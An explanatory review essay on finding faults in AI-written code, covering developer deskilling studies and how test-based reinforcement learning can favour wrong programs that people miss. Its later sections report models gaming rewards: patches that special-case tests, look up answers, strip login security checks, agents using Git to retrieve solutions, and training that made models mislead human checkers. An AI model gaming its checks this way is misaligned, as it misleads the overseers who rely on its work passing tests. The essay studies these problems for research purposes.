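Experienced developers search for faults partly by guessing which mistakes are likely. For example, they check the ends of loops because people often count one too many or one too few. If models make different mistakes, developers who rely on these habits could look in the wrong places.

Early models made some unusual mistakes. *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Tambon and colleagues described ten patterns of bugs in model-written code that differed from those in human code. It also cites a study by Fan and colleagues of Codex, an early code-writing model, which made many of the mistakes that people make but also wrote helper functions unrelated to the task and used names that suggested the wrong algorithm. A wrong name could be especially harmful, because the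 developers studied by Hofmeister and colleagues seem to have relied on names when they looked for faults.

Other early evidence suggests that models repeat human mistakes, including ones that people are slow to fix. In *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs* (2023), researchers took single-statement bugs that people had made and later fixed, and checked what Codex wrote in the same places. The bugs that Codex reproduced had originally survived for a median of 265 commits, compared with 106 for those where it wrote the correct version. Codex may tend to make mistakes that look right to people, or it may have copied the longer-lived bugs because they had more time to end up in its training data. As with the 148 days in Zhu and Godfrey's study, long survival mostly means that nobody noticed the bug.

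Ji and colleagues looked for model-written faults in real software by running a detector of model-written code on bugs that people had already identified and labelled. The detector flagged 10.8% of the bugs from a public database of security flaws and 5.6% of those from OSS-Fuzz, a service that tests open-source software with unusual inputs. Ji and colleagues stress that they had no record of who wrote the code, and there is good reason to doubt the detector. In the eight projects they studied from 2021 to 2025, the share of code it flagged fell while developers were using models more and more. The detector may be missing code from newer models, which would make both percentages too low.

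Even correct percentages wouldn't show that bugs in model-written code are harder to find. If models had written 10% of the code and 10% of the bugs, their code would be no more faulty than human-written code, and the percentages don't measure how long each bug took to diagnose.

Tang et al. and Pădurean et al. watched people repair mistakes made by models, but neither study included human mistakes for comparison, and both used models that are now far out of date. No study seems to have tested whether developers with long experience of debugging human-written code are worse at finding the mistakes that current models make.

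### How much difficulty comes from the machine source

For short pieces of code that a developer and an assistant wrote together, debugging time probably depends much less on the assistant's involvement than on whether the person debugging knows the code. Participants in the seeded-fault experiment needed about 170% more time per fault in unseen code than in their own. Borg and colleagues' interval for extending AI-assisted code runs from 46% less time to 33% more. If the same range applied to debugging, which nobody has shown, the 32 minutes that professionals took to diagnose a typical bug in human-written code would become about 17 to 43 minutes.

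That range shouldn't be applied to large programs that agents have written and extended by themselves. A machine-source effect is more plausible for these programs, mainly because there is more code. If an agent's version of a program were twice as long as a person's, and people searched both at the same speed, finding a fault would take twice as long even if every line were equally clear. A human programmer who wrote equally long code would cause the same problem. The effect of length would depend on how a particular model writes and what its users ask for, and the results for GPT-5.5 suggest that users can reduce it considerably.

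Unfamiliarity is harder to avoid, because when an agent writes a program alone, no one on the team knows the code. Zhu and Godfrey found that the original developer fixed more than half of the simple bugs in human-written code, but no one who debugs an agent's program starts with that developer's knowledge.

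## Whether developers lose the skill to repair code

A developer who is good at debugging can repair a program they have never seen, because they know how to reproduce a failure, guess at its cause and test the guess. As agents take over more of the programming, developers may get less practice at this. People who worry about this often confuse three different claims.

| Claim | What a study would have to do |
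|---|---|
| Beginners never acquire the skill | Randomly assign beginners to learn with or without AI, then have everyone debug without it |
| Experienced developers lose the skill through disuse | Test the same developers without AI before and after months of work with agents, and compare them with others who kept debugging by hand |
| The workforce ends up with fewer people who have the skill | Test representative samples of developers every few years |

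Each claim could be true without the others. If companies stopped hiring beginners, for example, they could eventually run short of people who can repair code even if no developer had lost the skill.

### Learning a new library with an AI assistant

The most direct evidence is about learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for asynchronous programming, to learn it with or without AI. In asynchronous programming, a program does other work while it waits for something slow, such as a download.

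They had up to 35 minutes to write both a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran and a function that fetched records and handled missing ones. Everyone had instructions and web search. The AI group also had a chat assistant that could read their code and write a complete solution on request. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz, without AI, on debugging, reading code and the ideas behind Trio. Participants knew a quiz was coming, but the researchers told them to work as fast as they could.

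The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The effect was fairly large (Cohen's *d* = 0.738, *p* = 0.01). Anthropic describes the AI group's score as "17% lower", but the difference is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter in relative terms. The paper itself reports a slightly smaller gap of 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, or about 15 percentage points.

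AI users finished about two minutes sooner on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. Some of them spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. However, everyone with AI completed both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

The gap was largest on the debugging questions. A likely reason is that people without AI encountered more errors, a median of three compared with one. Many of these errors came from misunderstanding Trio, such as calling a function without telling the program to wait for its result. People who had to work out what had gone wrong were learning what the quiz would test. But Shen and Tamkin hadn't planned to compare types of question, and the quiz had only a few of each type among its 14 questions.

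The researchers also watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users by how they had used the assistant.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
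| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it debug or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The 12 people who asked about concepts or explanations averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the group without AI. The other 12 averaged about 33%. Typing out the assistant's code instead of pasting it made no notable difference, so the higher scores seem to come from thinking about the code.

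These groups are tiny, and participants chose how to use the assistant. Someone who found Trio confusing might have kept asking for help with errors and also done badly on the quiz.

The experiment shows that people learned less about Trio, a library that was new to them, including people who could already program well. Anthropic calls the participants mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years. Nobody tested whether their general ability to debug had changed. Other writers sometimes treat the experiment as evidence that developers are losing skills. *Agents That Teach* (2026), for example, cites it as part of a pattern of "skill atrophy", in which abilities deteriorate without practice. But the participants had no skill in Trio to lose, and the whole session took about an hour, with the quiz straight after the tasks.

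### Learning less or forgetting faster

A low score on a delayed test can mean that someone learned little or that they forgot a lot. Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, tested 55 students twice to tell these apart. The students wrote three short C functions with either ChatGPT or ordinary web search, then answered questions about the tasks without seeing their code. They answered the same questions again two days later.

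| | ChatGPT | Web search |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the programming tasks | 89% | 69% |
| Recall straight afterwards | 41% | 53% |
| Recall two days later | 39% | 52% |

The ChatGPT group had learned less by the end of the session, but the groups did not differ significantly in how much they forgot afterwards. ChatGPT users had spent less time on the tasks (about 16 minutes compared with 24), which may partly explain why they remembered less. Two days is too short to reveal slow forgetting, and the questions didn't ask students to find faults.

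AI help doesn't always reduce learning. *It's Complicated* (2026) describes a controlled study of 69 beginners aged 10 to 17 in which an AI code generator improved their work during practice. Overall correctness on later tests without the tool did not differ significantly, either immediately or after a week. However, Balepur and colleagues also found that university students understood programs less well when they had built them with an agent.

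AI may also make people less persistent. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports randomized experiments with 1,222 people on mathematics and reading comprehension tasks. After using AI for 10 to 15 minutes, people performed worse and persisted less when they worked without it. Reduced persistence could matter a great deal for debugging, since the professionals in Böhme and colleagues' 2017 experiment needed about half an hour to diagnose a typical bug. But none of the 2026 experiments involved code, and the researchers warn against applying the result to all tasks.

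### Experienced developers and the loss of practice

The classic argument that automation erodes experts' skills comes from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which discusses industrial plants. Designers automate the routine work and leave people to take over when something goes wrong. But people keep the skills they need for taking over by doing the routine work, so automation removes their practice for rare interventions that are often harder than the routine work was. Bainbridge also noted that a newly automated plant relies on operators who learned to run it by hand, and that later operators won't have the same skills.

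Suppose a developer used to fix 100 bugs a year and an agent now fixes 95 of them. The developer gets a twentieth of the practice, and the five remaining bugs are the ones the agent could not fix.

Developers' own reports suggest that they haven't lost this much practice. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), developers said they stepped through code with a debugger less when programming with AI, but found and fixed bugs about as much as before. They may be asking an agent to find bugs that they would once have traced themselves, which would give them less practice at diagnosis. The survey doesn't show whether this is happening, and it didn't test anyone's skill.

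As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested how well experienced developers debug without AI before and after months of working with agents, so the claim that they are losing the skill to repair code seems untested. Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, surveyed 95 professionals twice, six months apart, and reported how their work and their experience of it had changed. They also asked how people thought AI had affected their skills, but didn't report the answers or test anyone's ability to debug. Sergeyuk, Serova and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving with AI*, analysed two years of activity logs from 800 developers, which record what people did in their code editors but not what they could have done without AI.

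### Fewer developers will work without AI

A study of skill loss needs a comparison group that works without AI, which is becoming hard to recruit. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran into this problem while studying how AI affects programming speed. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports its first trial, which randomly allowed or banned AI for each of 246 tasks by 16 developers. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, although the developers believed it had made them 20% faster. Since developers can misjudge their speed this badly, researchers shouldn't rely on them to notice a gradual loss of skill.

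METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February 2026 that the results had become unreliable because more developers were declining to take part. They didn't want to do half of their work without AI, even though they could choose their own tasks and METR offered $50 an hour. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour, which probably also made recruitment harder. Among the developers who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks for which AI was banned.

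METR estimated that AI reduced task time by 18% for developers from the first trial and 4% for new recruits, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger, because the people and tasks missing from the study were probably those AI helped most.

Developers who refuse to work without AI may still be able to do so. One compared working without it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber, which is a complaint about effort rather than ability. The refusals make skill loss harder to study, because a comparison group would have to avoid AI for months rather than for single tasks, and the people who agreed would probably be those who rely on AI least. Randomly assigning the volunteers would make the comparison fair, but the study would still miss the heaviest users, whose skills may be most at risk.

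In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the next pilot, about 25% did, despite stricter warnings. The researchers then changed recruitment platforms and checked screen recordings.

A more practical experiment would let all the developers use AI at work and randomly assign half of them to spend a few hours each month practicing debugging without it. Everyone would take a short debugging test at the start and again after a year. The experiment couldn't measure the whole effect of AI on debugging skill, but it could show whether practice makes a difference.

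### What pilots forget

Researchers know more about how disuse affects skills in other kinds of work. In a 1998 meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of earlier ones, Winfred Arthur and colleagues found that people lost more of a skill the longer they went without using it. After more than a year of disuse, performance had fallen by about 1.4 standard deviations, and the loss was greater for cognitive tasks than for physical ones. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, another meta-analysis, also links greater loss to longer disuse and heavier cognitive demands.

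These results are only a rough guide to software. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) notes that earlier reviews drew on a modest number of studies, most covering short periods. It combines far more evidence, 1,344 results from 457 reports, but covers skills that involve physical movement. Developers who use agents also still do some work with code, so they may lose less skill than people who stop entirely.

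Airline pilots are a closer match because they supervise automation while they work. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, had 16 Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged about 17,800 flight hours, fly a simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still read the instruments and control the aircraft by hand reasonably well, even when they rarely practised.

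The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. All 16 had trained to navigate by radio beacon, but none still practised it. When they had to navigate this way, they missed their assigned altitude 5 times out of 32, by an average of almost 4,700 feet. Altitude errors in the tests of hand control averaged less than 1,000 feet.

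One test was quite similar to debugging. Casner and colleagues made some instruments give false readings and secretly switched off the automatic warnings, so the pilots had to notice the problem and confirm it by comparing instruments. The researchers list recognizing these failures among the tasks that caused more frequent and serious problems.

Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on tended to do worse on the cognitive tasks. Supervising a machine may therefore preserve some skill if the supervisor follows what it is doing. But the study tested pilots only once, so it can't show how much their skills had declined. For evidence of decline, Casner and colleagues rely on a 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, who trained pilots until they were proficient and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots still controlled the aircraft well, but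 their memory for procedures and other cognitive skills had deteriorated significantly.

### What happened to doctors who used AI

Medical researchers have done the kind of before-and-after study that is missing for software. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the screen.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the 795 colonoscopies they performed in the three months before AI was introduced. Over the next three months they used AI for only some colonoscopies, and the rate in the 648 done without it was 22.4%. The drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence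 interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age, sex and reason for the examination.

Something other than AI may have caused the decline. The centres performed almost twice as many examinations in the second period, partly because Poland had suspended its screening programme, which let them take more patients from the waiting list. The doctors may have been more rushed, or the patients may have differed in ways that the adjustment missed. Even with AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than before they had AI. Either they had lost more skill than AI could make up for, or there were fewer adenomas to find. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

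A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it, and after they lost access to it. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) at least 5 millimetres across.

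| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. However, the trial could have missed a modest loss. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and this group had well over a year between the first and last phases to improve through ordinary experience.

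Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies disagree because they measured unaided work at different times. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The loss may therefore be temporary, perhaps because people pay less attention while they are used to having help. Even a temporary loss could affect developers, since most would keep using their agents and, like the Polish doctors, work alone only now and then.

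Neither study is a close match for repairing code. Spotting a polyp is more like noticing a failure than tracing its cause. Evidence is also scarce within medicine. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of lost skill after exposure to AI in only one study, the Polish one.

### Fewer new developers

Whether the workforce loses the skill to repair code depends on hiring as well as on what individual developers learn and forget. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites an analysis of payroll data by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen. They found that by September 2025, employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen about 20% from its peak in late 2022. *Vibe Coding* argues that if organisations stop hiring junior developers today, they will have no senior ones in five to ten years.

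That conclusion is too strong, because not all current developers will leave within ten years. Suppose 100 people can repair code, 4% of them leave the profession each year, and four newcomers normally replace them. If the number of newcomers fell by 20%, about 93 skilled people would remain after ten years. If only half of those newcomers learned to repair code without AI, about 80 would remain. Even with no newcomers, about 66 would remain.

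With these invented numbers, a shortage would develop slowly, so it would be easy to overlook. The numbers leave out any loss of skill among people who stay and any growth in the amount of code that needs repair. The payroll data doesn't measure how many developers can debug, and hiring can fall for reasons unrelated to AI.

### New skills and scheduled practice

One reply to these worries is that developers are exchanging old skills for more useful ones. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, which combined 13 field observations with a survey of 99 experienced developers, found that the developers planned before implementing and checked what agents produced. Vella and Blincoe call this kind of work "supervisory engineering", which includes directing AI, evaluating its output and correcting its mistakes. If developers can specify a program precisely and recognize a bad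 result, forgetting exactly how to write a loop may not matter much.

This reply is more convincing about writing code than about repairing it, because correcting an agent's mistakes can require debugging. Experienced developers also learned to judge code when they wrote most of it themselves, so their success doesn't show that someone who starts out with agents will learn to judge it equally well.

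Another reply is that people can practise on purpose, as aviation rules already require. According to Casner and colleagues, pilots can go almost two years without flying and still be allowed to fly by sight without passengers, but only six months for flying by instruments, which is more mentally demanding. Voluntary practice is less dependable. Of the 16 pilots in the simulator study, 11 at least sometimes turned off the autopilot to keep their skills sharp. Only two also turned off the flight director, which shows pilots what control movements to make, and nobody practised navigating by beacon. A company that leaves practice up to its developers may find that they skip the skills they use least.

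Software teams already have good material for practice, because their project histories contain old bugs along with the fixes. A developer could restore a faulty version, diagnose the failure without AI and compare the result with the original repair. Two hours a month would be little more than 1% of working time. Nobody appears to have tested how much practice developers would need, or whether old bugs would prepare them for the ones an agent can't fix.

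Developers might also practise during ordinary work if their tools left some of the thinking to them. *Agents That Teach* argues that agents should help developers keep learning, and some AI products already have learning modes. The evidence that design can help comes from school mathematics. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* cites a study in which high-school students who had practised with GPT-4 later did worse without it. A version that guided students through the work partly prevented this harm. A similar debugging tool could ask developers where they think the fault is before showing its own diagnosis.

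## How training can make faults harder for people to find

Whether people can find a fault depends on the code as well as their skill, and training influences the code a model writes. Developers often train coding models with *reinforcement learning*, which scores a model's outputs and makes high-scoring outputs more likely. For code, the score, called the *reward*, usually comes from running tests. If the tests check too little, this training can favour wrong programs whose faults people are likely to miss.

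### How a weak check favours hidden faults

In GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several programs for the same task. A program that passes all the tests gets a reward of 1, and any other program gets 0. Training then makes programs with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. If all the programs pass or all of them fail, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that task.

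This reward can't separate correct programs from wrong ones that pass. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training removes every program that fails the tests and leaves the balance among the others unchanged:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 30% | 60% |
| Wrong, and fails the tests | 50% | 0% |
| Wrong, but passes the tests | 20% | 40% |
| Share of wrong programs that pass | 29% | 100% |

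The model is now right twice as often, but someone who checks its programs with similar tests used to catch five out of seven wrong ones and now catches none. This can happen without the model intending to mislead anyone or learning a new trick, because it was already writing wrong programs that such tests miss before training. The same thing can happen when a hurried person gives the scores, since a program whose fault takes too long to find earns the full reward.

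The example assumes that people check programs in much the same way as the reward does. If they don't, the reward can miss faults that people would find easily. In *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (Fetanat, 2026), a language model judged answers to 421 coding problems by reading them without running them. In one batch, two thirds of the answers weren't valid Python, nearly always because of a wrong closing bracket, and the judge approved 61% of the invalid answers. A programmer who ran one would get an error message straight away. Fetanat couldn't establish why so many answers in the batch were invalid, so the result isn't evidence of *reward gaming*, which means earning a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure.

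### A model rewarded for passing two simple tests

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used a reward that resembled the way people check code. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward usually comes from a model trained to imitate people's judgements, but the researchers had too few human judgements of programs to train one. In a pilot study, people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers gave a reward of 1 to any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem, out of an average of about 34. This reward correlated with people's verdicts almost as strongly as those verdicts correlated with each other (0.59 versus 0.63).

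The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model with this reward. Ten students with Python experience then judged its programs for 250 competition-style problems, without knowing whether the model had written a program before or after the training. They had ten minutes per program, could write and run their own tests, and earned up to $9 for a correct verdict.

| | Before training | After training |
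|---|---|---|
| Wrong programs that students approved | 29.6% | 47.9% |
| Students' verdicts that were mistaken | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Students' overall approval rate rose by 14.3 percentage points, although the programs were hardly more likely to be correct. The students checked the later programs at least as carefully, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests. Even so, nine of the ten students made more mistakes with the later programs.

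The layout of code can expose or hide a fault, as two incorrect programs show. The earlier one made its main decision in a short function called `check`, which looked only at the two ends of a stretch of numbers, and students easily found the mistake there. The later one had no functions of its own, only nested loops and conditions. Students couldn't follow its logic, so they relied on tests, all of which it passed. But it passed only 26.8% of the problem's full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier program. In general, the model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more complex logic after training.

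After training, the model also made fewer of the mistakes that students looked for first. In one problem, the program had to determine whether a cinema clerk could give everyone in a queue the right change. The program written before training looked up the previous two customers without checking that there were two, and students quickly noticed. The program written after training avoided this mistake and passed all five tests that students wrote, but it was still wrong. Avoiding the mistake was an improvement, but it also removed a clue that had helped students reject a bad program.

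Wen and colleagues also trained the model with all the tests as the reward and had people judge its answers to 160 of the problems. The model became more accurate, and their approval of wrong programs rose much less. This suggests that most of the harm came from the weak reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

The students only had to say whether a program was correct. The experiment therefore measured how well people notice that something is wrong, but not how long they would take to find the faulty lines or repair them.

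### Problems with the training set-up

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that flaws in the training probably inflated these results. They had planned to build on the experiment but found problems when they ran its code. Their article appeared in the blog track of ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

In the programming half, the software cut off each problem description after 384 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words). About a third of the descriptions were longer than this, so the model may have lacked information it needed. Its programs were also limited to 384 tokens. A program that reached the limit unfinished would probably fail the tests, so training may have favoured short, dense code. That could explain why the later programs were harder to read, even if the two-test reward didn't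 contribute.

Chandna and colleagues retrained a model only for the other half of the experiment, on question answering. The model had to choose between two answers to a question about a long story and argue for its choice. The software had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to settle the question. The model that gave the rewards didn't see the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding convincing but couldn't check whether the answer was right.

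In their version of the experiment, Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full story and replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment. They no longer saw rewards rise while accuracy fell.

Wen and colleagues told Chandna and colleagues that the limit on information was deliberate, because human judges also have to work with limited information. Chandna's team objects that the original paper never mentioned this, and that developers of real systems would treat such cuts as serious bugs.

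The failed replication is also harder to interpret than its summary suggests. Chandna and colleagues attribute all of the reward gaming to the missing text. But when they cut the stories again and kept their other changes, the gaming didn't return, although the model learned very little, so the newer model or another of their changes must explain part of the difference. They didn't have the computing resources to test each change separately, since every run took eight high-end graphics processors about three days.

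They didn't repeat the programming training or either of the human studies, so for programming they offer a plausible alternative explanation rather than a failed replication. They also accept that the general risk is real, and that training on people's approval gives models an incentive to mislead people.

Whatever the cause, students did approve more of the wrong programs written after training. The length limit is a good explanation for dense code with few helper functions, but a weaker one for wrong programs that passed the students' simple tests, because the reward selected for such programs. Approval of wrong programs also rose much less in the run that used all the tests, even though that run probably had the same length limit. Repeating the programming half with complete descriptions and a generous length limit would help separate the two causes.

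The size of the effect is a poor guide to current models. The experiment used a small model that is now old, and only ten people judged its programs. The test of whether individual students got worse was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.049).

### Wrong code that real test suites accept

Wen and colleagues chose a weak reward on purpose, but wrong programs also pass the tests that developers use in real training. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026), Zhang, Xu and colleagues audited SWE-Gym, a collection of tasks from open-source projects. In each task, an agent has to fix a reported problem and earns a reward if its patch passes hidden tests. Of the 1,854 different patches that passed, 26.1% were wrong. At least one wrong patch passed in 224 of the 432 tasks that had any passing patches.

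The auditors counted a patch as wrong only if they could run an example in which it broke something that had worked before. They didn't count patches that fixed only part of the reported problem, so the true share of wrong patches is probably higher. Breaking something that had worked before was the most common mistake among the professionals in Böhme and colleagues' 2017 experiment.

Some tests in SWE-Gym could also reject a reasonable fix. The auditors found at least one such test in 55% of the tasks whose tests they judged. One task asked for a warning message without specifying the wording, but the hidden test accepted only the original developers' exact sentence. Training on that task rewards a model for guessing the sentence.

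Wrong patches have already ended up in data that developers used to train a model. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examined 873 records of an agent's work from the training data of SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding model. The developers had kept each record because its patch passed the tests. In 19.4% of the records, the patch behaved differently from the known correct fix in a situation that the task described. Many of these differences were harmless, but an AI reviewer judged 6.9% of all the patches to be wrong. When a second AI reviewer was added, the estimate was 6.4% if both had to judge a patch wrong and 10.5% if one was enough. No person checked either reviewer's verdicts.

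Some of the wrong patches would be easy to recognize by reading them. One made an exception for the exact item the test examined, and another detected the test's random numbers and looked up the answers in a table. Others would be harder to notice. One removed security checks from code that handles logins, and logins would still work normally for honest users.

### Whether training exploits the gaps

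In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Chuyifei Zhang (2026) directly tested how gaps in the tests affect training. Zhang preregistered the main questions and analyses, fixing them before seeing the data, and then trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same 250 short Python tasks. One copy earned rewards by passing the original tests, about three per task, and the other by passing about a hundred additional tests per task. Zhang repeated this with five random starting points.

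Before training, Zhang had the model write 16 programs per task. For 77 of the 250 tasks, at least one program passed the original tests but failed the additional ones. During training, 45.9% of the rewarded programs for these 77 tasks failed the additional tests, compared with 2.1% for the other tasks. A detailed audit found that about half of the failing programs (48%, 95% interval 36% to 61%) were actually wrong. Most of the others failed because of problems with the additional tests, such as inputs the task didn't allow.

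The model didn't get better at exploiting the gaps. Programs that failed the additional tests made up about 15% of the rewarded programs both early and late in training, and the model had produced many of the same wrong outputs before training. On new tasks, the copy trained with the additional tests was only 0.2 percentage points more accurate, and Zhang could rule out an advantage of more than about 0.75 points. Runs twice as long with two other small models showed no increase either, although a moderate one could have gone unnoticed in one of them. Zhang concludes that training selected mistakes the model already made and didn't teach it new ones.

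Even if the share of passing programs that are wrong stays the same, the remaining mistakes may become harder for people to find. In the invented example, 40% of the passing programs are wrong both before and after training, but after training every wrong program passes the tests. Neither Zhang's experiment nor the SWE-Gym audit had people check the programs, so neither can show whether the faults became harder to find.

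The SWE-Gym researchers also tried to close some of the gaps in the tests. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model on 512 audited tasks, 143 of which had new tests. These tests caught about a quarter of the wrong patches. The model passed the new tests at most 1.8 percentage points more often than a model trained without them would have. In training without the new tests, the share of passing patches that would have failed them stayed at about 19% throughout. At this scale, the gaps seem to let wrong code persist more than they increase its share.

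Larger models may be better at finding gaps. According to the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), agents learned to look up the correct solution using various commands of the version-control program Git, and did so more as they became more capable, even though the developers had already removed the most obvious routes to it. This shows that training can teach agents to get around a task, though it doesn't hide faults, because a copied solution would normally be correct. The developers also had models write tests for other tasks and kept those with the most agreement in a majority vote. If most of the voters shared a misunderstanding, the tests could reward it.

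Stronger models' mistakes may also be harder to recognize. In an exploratory part of the study, Chuyifei Zhang asked DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model, to tell correct programs from wrong ones that had passed the original tests. Given one of each, it would rate the correct program higher about 89% of the time when the small model had written them, but only 62% of the time when DeepSeek had. Guessing would give 50%. Another large model did about equally badly on DeepSeek's programs, so a tendency to overlook its own mistakes doesn't fully explain DeepSeek's difficulty. But the two sets contained different programs, and people might find different mistakes hard to spot than models do.

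### Rewards from users' reactions

Some companies train coding models on what users do with the code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor turns users' reactions to its Composer model into rewards and releases a new version as often as every five hours. In one comparison, Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often after this training, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

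Most of this feedback arrives within an hour of an edit, so a faulty edit can look like a success if nobody notices the fault in that time. Jackson and colleagues argue that reward gaming is harder to get away with when the users are real, because they are trying to get something done and will object if it doesn't work. Each attempt to game the reward then reveals a flaw in it.

Correcting the reward is a good defence against problems that somebody notices. Cursor's model Composer once learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor saw the number of edits falling and changed the reward. But a fault that stays hidden for months causes no complaints during training, so the company would have no reason to correct the reward.

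### What test-based training does to readability

There seems to be no published experiment that compares how easily people can debug a current model's code before and after test-based training. The available evidence is about related effects.

Tests usually check only whether a program gives the right result. *RLPF* (2026) compares a model rewarded only for correct programs with one also rewarded for fast ones. Both produced about the same share of correct programs, but many of the first model's correct programs were slow. Training only for correctness may likewise neither improve readability nor penalize it, but the experiment didn't measure readability.

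Training can also make models' responses longer. Kadam cites research showing that reward models trained on people's preferences tend to favour long answers, and that GRPO is biased towards long responses, especially wrong ones. But much of a response can be reasoning that the model writes before the program, and Kadam found no direct measurement of whether longer reasoning leads to longer code.

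The trends in newer models' code don't settle whether test-based rewards make code harder to read. Orlanski and colleagues found growing complexity in agents' programs, but it may have causes other than these rewards, since the models had been through several kinds of training. Kadam found that more capable models write more maintainable code. This is some evidence against severe damage to readability, but the models' developers may have been correcting such damage in other ways.

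Automatic scores might miss some of the damage. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) reports that complexity and verbosity don't fully explain why agents' code and people's code differ in maintainability. To measure properly how training affects fault-finding, researchers would train two copies of a current model, one with weak tests and one with thorough tests, and time people as they looked for faults in both copies' programs.

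Developers could also reward readability directly, but a poorly chosen measure gives the model a new way to game its reward. Jackson and colleagues mention that a model can learn to split code into artificially small functions to improve its complexity score. Someone tracing a failure through that code would have to follow it from one tiny function to the next.

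## Training models to write code whose faults people can find

Developers can also reward a model for work that people find easy to check. *Legibility* is how easily a weaker checker, human or machine, can tell whether an output is right. The best-known experiment on training for legibility used school mathematics, not code. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues trained a model at OpenAI to write solutions that a much smaller model could check. They then tested whether people also found those solutions easier to check.

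For comparison, the researchers also trained a model only to get the right answer. It became accurate, but its solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways. Late in training, they were largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was right became slower and less accurate, especially on problems the model often got wrong.

Wen and colleagues' disputed experiment based the reward on a weak set of tests. The mathematics experiment based it on an exact check of every final answer, and people still found the solutions harder to judge. Better tests alone may therefore not keep a model's work legible.

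### How a prover-verifier game works

The *verifier* is a small model that scores how convincing a solution is. The *prover* is a larger model that writes the solutions in either a helpful or a sneaky role, set by its instructions. It should write correct solutions in the helpful role and wrong ones in the sneaky role, and in both cases the verifier should score them as convincing.

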